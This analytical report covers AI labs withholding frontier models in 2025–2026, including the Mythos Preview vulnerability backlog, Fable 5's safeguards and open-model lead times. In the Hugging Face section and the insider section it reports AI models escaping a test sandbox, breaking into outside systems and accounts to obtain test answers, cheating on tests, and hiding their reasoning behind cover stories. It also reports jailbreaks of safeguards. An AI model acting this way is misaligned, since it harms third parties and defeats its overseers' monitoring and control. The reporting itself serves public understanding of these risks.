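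OpenAI could release its main models quickly because it withheld only the more permissive versions. It released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a security version in limited preview.

### More flaws than anyone could repair

Anthropic has published far more about its own search of open-source software than about its partners' work. By 22 May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview and found 6,202 serious flaws, by the model's own estimate.

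That estimate was too high. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 91% were real flaws but only 62% were serious. At that rate, the true number of serious flaws would be nearly 3,900, which is still a huge amount of work for the people who maintain the software, many of whom are volunteers.

Anthropic also keeps a public record of what happens to flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and eWeek reported more of them in *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Anthropic (2026) last updated the record on 2 November.

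| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the backlog still grew. Over those 164 days, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about 3. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if nobody reported another.

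The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw is harmless enough to leave alone, or fix one without announcing it. The counts are still changing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November, mainly because the company found duplicate reports. The record also covers other Claude models, so not everything in it came from Mythos Preview.

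Repair is slow because each flaw needs several pieces of skilled human work:

1. A reviewer reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
2. The reviewer checks that nobody has already fixed it, and writes a report.
3. The maintainer reads the report, works out a change that removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and releases a new version.
4. Everyone who uses the software installs that version.

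Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but these steps still had to follow. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws that hadn't been patched yet, which would make it too low.

The record doesn't cover the fourth step. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, but a hospital that never installs the fix is no safer. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who can study it to learn what the flaw was.

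Companies repairing their own code moved much faster and did not need to wait for an outside volunteer to read a report. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. The comparison is rough, because their flaws may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that most defenders were not held back by a lack of access to a model that was better at finding flaws.

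The head start was also shorter than the industry's usual disclosure period. Researchers who find a flaw normally give the software's maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with similar underlying abilities, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, when a maintainer who received a report on 7 April would still have had almost four weeks left. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded from the May figures that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck.

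### Sixteen days ahead

According to Axios, Anthropic estimated in April that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. OpenAI took 16 days, releasing GPT‑5.5 on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026).

A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a comparison of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview that included expert-level puzzles in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4%.

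AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. Nobody was defending the network, so neither result shows that the models could successfully attack a well-protected company network.

Anthropic regained some of its lead within weeks. It gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, which had matched the version Anthropic announced, finished it in 3 of 10 in the updated results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reported that the newer version was the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system.

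AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models were well ahead of that trend. Anthropic's forecast of at least six months would have been reasonable if Mythos Preview had been the only exception, but OpenAI made a similar jump at about the same time.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to refuse harmful requests and added other safeguards, so the public could not freely use all of its capabilities. But AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours, a way past the safeguards that worked on every malicious security request they tried. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

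How long Anthropic's partners had an advantage therefore depended on the attacker. Against attackers skilled enough to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards, it lasted about 16 days after the announcement, plus the few weeks of access that some partners had before it. It lasted longer against attackers who couldn't get around those safeguards and against anyone relying on open-weight models, which were still some months behind in cybersecurity.

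A month after GPT-5.5's release, Anthropic was still writing that models with similar skills would "soon be more broadly available".

### Uninvited users

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

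Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its outside suppliers. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. If so, the access did little harm. But the group reportedly had the model for two weeks, in which it could have done a lot if it had wanted to attack something, even though Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully and was monitoring for misuse.

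The group had access to the hosted model, and neither report suggested that the group had copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off access, as OpenAI had done when artists opened Sora to the public.

### The charge of marketing

Critics had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2, and Anthropic faced the same accusation from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, among others. Saying that a product is too powerful to sell is an effective advertisement, particularly for a company that also sells security tools.

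GPT-5.5 gave the critics better evidence. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and already generally available. He also linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model and wrote that this model was just as good but needed more help from the user.

The Decoder suggested another reason for the delay, that Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. If so, caution was a convenient explanation for a delay the company couldn't avoid.

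Others thought the danger was real. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published on the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the industry time to prepare. Zvi argued that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 out of general caution about an unfamiliar technology, whereas Anthropic feared a specific harm, that a public release would let anyone with a credit card find unknown flaws in essentially all the world's important software.

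Independent evidence supports the claims about Mythos Preview's abilities. AISI ran its own tests of the model, Mozilla repaired the flaws, and outside firms have confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed from Anthropic's models. Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of flaws it had not yet disclosed, so that anyone can later check that it did not invent or alter them.

The disagreement was partly about which skill mattered. Schneier compared models' ability to find flaws, and Anthropic agreed that many public models could already find large numbers of them. Anthropic had been most worried about the ability to write exploits, at which Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6. A small model that can find the same flaw with expert help also poses a different kind of danger from one that can find and exploit it overnight for someone with no training.

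The critics were right that Anthropic benefited from the publicity and overestimated its lead. But GPT-5.5's release does not show that Anthropic was wrong to be careful in early April. If two companies have equally dangerous models and one releases its model, the other's caution may become less useful, but the danger is still real. The decision also kept Anthropic from selling its best model to most customers for two months.

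### Fable 5

In April Anthropic said that it wanted to offer models of this strength to all its customers once it could reliably block their most dangerous uses. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and on 2 June it said again that it had not yet developed them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were ready.

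Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had last said this one week before the release.

The safeguards can't have gone from inadequate to adequate in that week, unless Anthropic was waiting for a last round of test results. More likely, it settled for less precise safeguards. On 2 June it had said the difficulty was building safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers without getting in the way of legitimate security work. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but not precise. Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than it would have liked and would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

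Fable 5 uses safety classifiers to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts at distillation. When a classifier detects one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. Most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch.

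The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. AISI had made progress towards one in a short early test, though. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them. To help with this, it began keeping 30 days of records of all use of the model, including use by business customers.

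On the same day, existing Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5, which Anthropic (2026) described as another configuration of the same model, without the block on security work. OpenAI already had this arrangement, with a guarded model for the public and a more permissive one for approved defenders. With classifiers this strong in April, Anthropic could probably have released Mythos Preview in the same way.

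The new model was also 60% cheaper to use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while partners paid $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but the cut fits The Decoder's suspicion that computing power partly explained the delay. As with Sora and o3, the public received a later model that was cheaper to run than the one it had waited for.

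### Three days on sale, then a shutdown

Fable 5 had been public for three days when, on 12 June, the US government issued an export-control order and Anthropic shut the model down for all users, including Americans. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

Export controls normally restrict what a company can supply to foreigners, and US rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities may find it simplest to shut everyone out, which may be why Anthropic cut off Americans too.

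The order makes it harder to say how long the withholding lasted. Anthropic kept Mythos-level ability from the public for 63 days after announcing it, and the shutdown made it unavailable for another 19. Ordinary customers could use a model of this class on only three of the 85 days from 7 April to 1 July.

The two delays had different causes. In April, Anthropic held back a model that it thought was unsafe to sell. In June, it judged the new model safe enough, but the government stopped it. The developers of GPT-2, the first Claude and GPT-4 had decided when the public would get those models. The Fable 5 order showed that a government could reverse such a decision within days, at least for a model that ran on the company's own servers.

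The shutdown probably did little for defenders. Fable 5 already blocked most security requests, and GPT-5.5 had been on sale for seven weeks. Maintainers had 19 more days to patch their software, but judging by Anthropic's record, they probably needed years.

Anthropic kept the division between public and approved users after Fable 5 returned. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for models with fewer restrictions, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the program's three tiers.

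## Models used inside the labs and not released, 2025 and 2026

A developer can keep a model from the public and still use it every day, for example to write code, generate training data, run experiments or attempt a famous mathematical problem. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, but the company then named the model, published a system card and let about 50 organisations try it. For several other models from 2025 and 2026, the public learned little beyond what the model had achieved or, in one case, what it had broken into.

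It is hard to measure how long models like these were withheld, because some were research prototypes that nobody meant to sell and so have no release date. What the company was using the model for, and whether anyone outside the company could check, matter more.

### Gold medals in mathematics

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model worked within the contest's time limits, without internet access or other tools, and OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs.

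Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the result, wrote that GPT-5 was coming soon but was a different model. OpenAI did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics for several months. Altman said "many months" and described the model as an experiment with techniques that OpenAI would use in later models. Neither gave safety as the reason.

Google announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think system. The contest's coordinators marked the proofs. On 1 August Google released a faster version of Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan, but it reached only bronze-medal standard in Google's tests. Google gave the gold-medal version, which could take hours to work on a problem, to a small group of mathematicians and academics. This was close to a staged release, whereas OpenAI offered the public no version of its olympiad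 model that summer.

In late November the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported that the model had also solved five of the six problems. Anyone with enough hardware could then run a model with roughly the ability OpenAI had shown four months earlier. It is harder to say when OpenAI's customers got that ability, because OpenAI had presented its model as an experiment and not as an early version of a particular product.

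### The unreleased Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a staff member had asked an "unreleased research version of Claude" to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function, the points where its value is zero, all lie on a single line. Claude failed to prove it but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

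About three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

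Alpöge credited "Claude" in the announcement. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that this was another unreleased "research" version. That description doesn't show whether it was the model from August, how much better it was than the Claude on sale, or how much computing power the proof took. Mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model, but they can't infer the model's other abilities from it.

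OpenAI was doing similar work. Mills reported that one of its unreleased models had helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

### The cryptographic findings

The companies withheld the cryptographic findings as well as the models. On 30 November, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown.

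Five days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) confirmed that there had been a discovery. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. Beyond saying that the models were unreleased, they told the public almost nothing about them.

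The obvious reason for secrecy was that publishing the details could help attackers before anyone had replaced the affected systems. But secrecy also meant that outsiders could not check the findings as they could check Alpöge's proof. The best outside evidence came from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed after a briefing from the US that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

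Keeping the models private also gives only limited protection here. If two companies can find such weaknesses separately, a third may do so too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An unreleased model had already caused harm outside the company that developed it that July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the infrastructure behind its model-sharing site and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible.

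On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the intruder at Hugging Face was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. It had turned off their safety classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI thought they had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths to do so.

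One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first called the other "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested a future product. A week later, OpenAI said the model was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release and had now deactivated and encrypted. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, an update OpenAI published in September, attributed the break-in mainly to the internal model. At that time, the break-in was still the most severe case of this kind that OpenAI had found.

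OpenAI also disclosed that the models got into one account on each of four other services during the incident, and into a few more accounts during other tests.

Withholding the stronger model from the public didn't prevent this incident, since no customer was involved, though it made the model easy to shut down afterwards. The test was unusual because OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that everyday internal use leads to break-ins. But developers have to run tests like this to find out how dangerous a model is before they can decide whether to release it.

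According to Axios, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, the company had described a separate incident in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had also escaped from internal tests, and that some had hacked into real systems.

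### Employees who doubt that release is safe

By November some people close to the work wanted the companies to keep their strongest models internal. Mills reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates, though that number doesn't show what share of the staff agreed with them.

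The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Mills described two technical causes:

- **Cheating on tests.** Developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests. As a model becomes more capable, it also gets better at finding ways to pass by cheating, as o3 had done when it tampered with a timer.
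- **Hidden reasoning.** Developers look for bad behaviour by reading what a reasoning model writes before it answers. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story".

Both problems concern the model's own behaviour. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview mainly because of what people might do with it, and could reduce much of that risk by choosing who used it. Choosing users helps less if even the developer can't control the model.

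Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell narrower products built on them, for example in science or mathematics. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility began during training and included its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

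The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point. Keeping a model internal protects against misuse by outsiders, but accidents can still happen in testing, thieves can still try to steal the weights, and the developer can still use the model to build a stronger one. Fewer people are also looking for the model's faults, and governments and the public may not know that they have anything to prepare for.

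Releasing a model that its developer cannot control would probably be more dangerous than using it internally, because millions of people would have access to it. But if the sources are right about how poorly the companies can control these models, using them internally also needs a strong justification.

### Three kinds of delay at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published six days after the Axios report, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies needed to slow down but not stop. He thought stopping was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the technology would bring great benefits. He also announced three measures at Anthropic.

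| Measure | What stops | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Training and internal use | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Pretraining delay | The main training run of the next model | Other research, and use of existing models | January 2027 at the earliest |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Other uses of the model | 14 days after training, for each such model |

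Anthropic's release pause is withholding in the ordinary sense, because the company postponed some launches of models that were finished or nearly finished. Its classifiers, which detect misuse by customers, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. The pause therefore mainly protects the public from customers who would misuse the models.

Anthropic's pretraining delay, from November to January, held back a model that did not exist yet. Amodei said the company wanted the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the next model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

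Some news coverage confused these two measures. CyberScoop and Nolan both described the six weeks as a pause in releasing a model, but Amodei wrote that the company had delayed "the pretraining of our next model" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The release pause had no fixed length.

The 14-day wait is the only one of the three that restricts what Anthropic does with a model it has already trained. It addresses the worry that each model will help build the next one faster than people can check the results. Anthropic called the wait an experiment, and it would apply to every model that "advances the frontier". Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had limited internal use of one frontier model while the company continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

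### What the delays are worth

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed about how much time the pretraining delay would gain for the world. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the group's model it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher.

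The estimate of two to three days is only about 5% to 7% of six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods in December, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

The group expected much more from the 14-day wait, provided Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI was speeding up AI research. The wait would then delay the full automation of that research by a median of about 2 weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. A single wait would have little effect, but the delays add up because the company has to wait again after each new model, and each postponed improvement leaves it with weaker tools for making the next one.

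Amodei proposed that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that this would delay the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, generously assuming that the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. They explained that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker than the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

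These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. They also leave out much of Anthropic's stated reason for delaying pretraining. If the company used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only two days. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how good Anthropic's security was in November and how much it had improved by January.

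Some evidence suggests that the company was serious. Nolan reported that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. On the other hand, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market open after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage. Critics had also been accusing the company of speeding up the race, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public.

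One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one group of models and was now using its computing power for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably expose it. Settling this question would require more than the essay, such as a record of how Anthropic used its chips from November to January.

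The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to check this. CyberScoop reported that METR, SecureBio and Accenture had "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei wanted the law to require such access at all frontier companies, along with a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Lifland supported both proposals but thought making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

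## Whether withholding kept rivals behind

Amodei thought six weeks was a long delay because the leading American companies are so closely matched. If so, what competitors can learn about a model while it is private matters a great deal.

### What competitors miss

Distillation is the most direct way to catch up with a stronger model. A competitor sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. This takes much less work than figuring out how to make a model solve long problems, because the answers already show how. But the competitor needs an account to collect them, so nobody can distil a model that has no users. Limiting access is nearly as safe, unless a partner or an intruder passes the answers on.

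Withholding a model also leaves competitors with no product to study. They can't see which tasks it handles well, how long it takes, or what customers will pay for. They may also lack proof that an approach works, which matters when they are deciding whether to spend a large sum on a training run.

A developer that announces a model without releasing it shows rivals that such a model can be built but withholds its outputs. OpenAI did this with Sora and o3. With GPT-4, it withheld both the outputs and the evidence of what the model could do, at least until Microsoft put the model into Bing.

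### How a lead leaks

Research papers can reveal a method before any product appears. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cites two early signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning models: a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of a solution, and the hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker-playing AI. By mid-2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer.

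People also take knowledge with them when they leave. Google kept LaMDA private, but De Freitas and Shazeer left and built a chatbot at Character.AI. Anthropic's founders had likewise come from OpenAI.

Rivals may also make the same discovery independently. According to The Decoder, Britain's AISI thought hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, OpenAI did not need to learn anything from Claude Mythos Preview to match it.

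### Four leads

A developer's lead is the time from when it had a capability to when a rival matched it. Each lead in the table starts from the earliest date the developer is known to have had the model. For o3, a rival counts as having matched it once the rival reached the released version's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Developer had it by | First match by a rival | Closed or open weights | Lead | Firm or approximate | First open-weights match |
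|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 Feb 2019 | Unpublished replicas, by Aug 2019 | Closed | About 6 months | Approximate | OpenGPT-2, by 29 Aug 2019 (196 days) |
| Sora | 15 Feb 2024 | Kling and Dream Machine, Jun 2024 | Closed | About 4 months | Approximate | Not established |
| o3 | 20 Dec 2024 | xAI's Grok 4, 9 Jul 2025 | Closed | 201 days | Approximate | Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan 2026 (403 days) |
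| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | Closed | 58 days | Firm, counting to public release | GLM-5.3, about 28 Aug 2026 (about 185 days) |

The true leads could be longer or shorter than these figures. Each developer probably had its model for some time before the date in the second column, which would make the lead longer. But most of the matches are dated by a rival's release, and the rival must also have had its model before then, which would make the lead shorter.

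The result also depends on what counts as a match. Sora's lead lasted four months if it ended when the public could use other generators of realistic video. If a rival had to beat Sora in a direct comparison, the lead lasted about ten months, until Google announced Veo 2 in December.

The o3 figure is imprecise because the scores behind it each have a margin of error of several points. Grok 4 scored 147.4 and o3 scored 147.3. Google's June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.7, and counting that as a match would cut the lead to 179 days. A stricter test, such as requiring a rival to match the ARC-AGI score of o3's December version, would lengthen the lead.

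For Mythos Preview, the date of the first open-weights match depends heavily on the test:

- **Finding bugs.** SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched Mythos at this. That model came out in June 2026, about four months after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview.
- **Building exploits.** Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They pointed to GLM-5.3, whose weights came out about six months after Anthropic began using its model.
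- **Attacking a simulated network.** In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the first open-weights model to match Mythos 5 was one whose weights came out in November, more than eight months after February. Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, so this test was harder to pass.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because it could build exploits, so the six-month figure seems the most relevant, though it is approximate. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

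Z.ai also briefly withheld GLM-5.3. The company said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to publicise this, but anyone with the weights can check the result.

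### The usual lag of open models

Researchers usually measure open models' lag behind closed ones from the date the closed model becomes public. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's previous estimate.

The lag of open-weight models grows by a day each day and falls when a better open model is released. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

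Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability are mostly longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months for models tested that summer, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though AISI had fewer of the long tests and gave them less weight.

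Across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by roughly 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers may train on the public questions or very similar tasks, which makes their models look better than they are. Part of the difference may also arise because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and a faulty setup can lower the scores.

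Open models also seem to be catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that an open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the next generation. They still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although the open model Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

### The distance to models nobody can use

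These lags all leave out the time a closed model spends in private. Edwards and Emberson acknowledged that unreleased models probably make the true gap larger, and Raschka made a similar point. Converting a public lag into a lead requires adding the time the leader kept its model private and subtracting the time the rival kept its own model private.

Counting private use can change which lab appears ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 47 days before Anthropic's Fable 5, so Anthropic was behind by release date. But Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for 105 days before Fable 5 came out, and adding those days gives the 58-day lead in the table. The time OpenAI had GPT-5.5 before releasing it should then be subtracted, but OpenAI has not said how long that was. If it had finished GPT-5.5 two months before release, Anthropic had no lead.

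Open models are probably further behind the strongest private models than the published lags suggest. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February, 114 days before it released Fable 5. An open model four months behind Fable 5 would be almost eight months behind Anthropic's private model, minus the time its own developer had kept it private. Nobody outside the companies has the scores or dates needed to make this calculation for the unreleased models that employees described in November 2026.

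### Did OpenAI's announcements help its rivals?

DeepSeek's open reasoning model R1 came out too soon after the o3 announcement to have been a response to it. R1 is more likely to have been a response to o1-preview, which came out 130 days earlier. But people could use o1-preview, so rivals could learn more from it than from an announcement. OpenAI also hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made the model harder to copy. The research already under way by mid-2024 suggests that some rivals would have built reasoning models anyway, though perhaps with less money and urgency.

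The o3 announcement may have helped the models that followed, because its scores showed that reasoning models were still improving quickly and gave competitors a good reason to spend more on them. About 201 days after the announcement, Grok 4 matched the released version of o3. For the first 117 of those days, xAI could not use the full model, but it could see o3's scores and could have used them to set a target. But xAI, Google and Anthropic had already had months to respond to o1, and nobody has published evidence that the o3 scores changed their plans.

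The case of reasoning models only weakly supports the claim that early announcements help rivals. The effect is probably largest when an announcement shows that something unexpected is possible, and by December 2024 AI researchers already knew that reasoning models worked.

### The accusations of distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

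According to the agencies, the companies got around regional bans by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If one route closed, automated systems switched to another.

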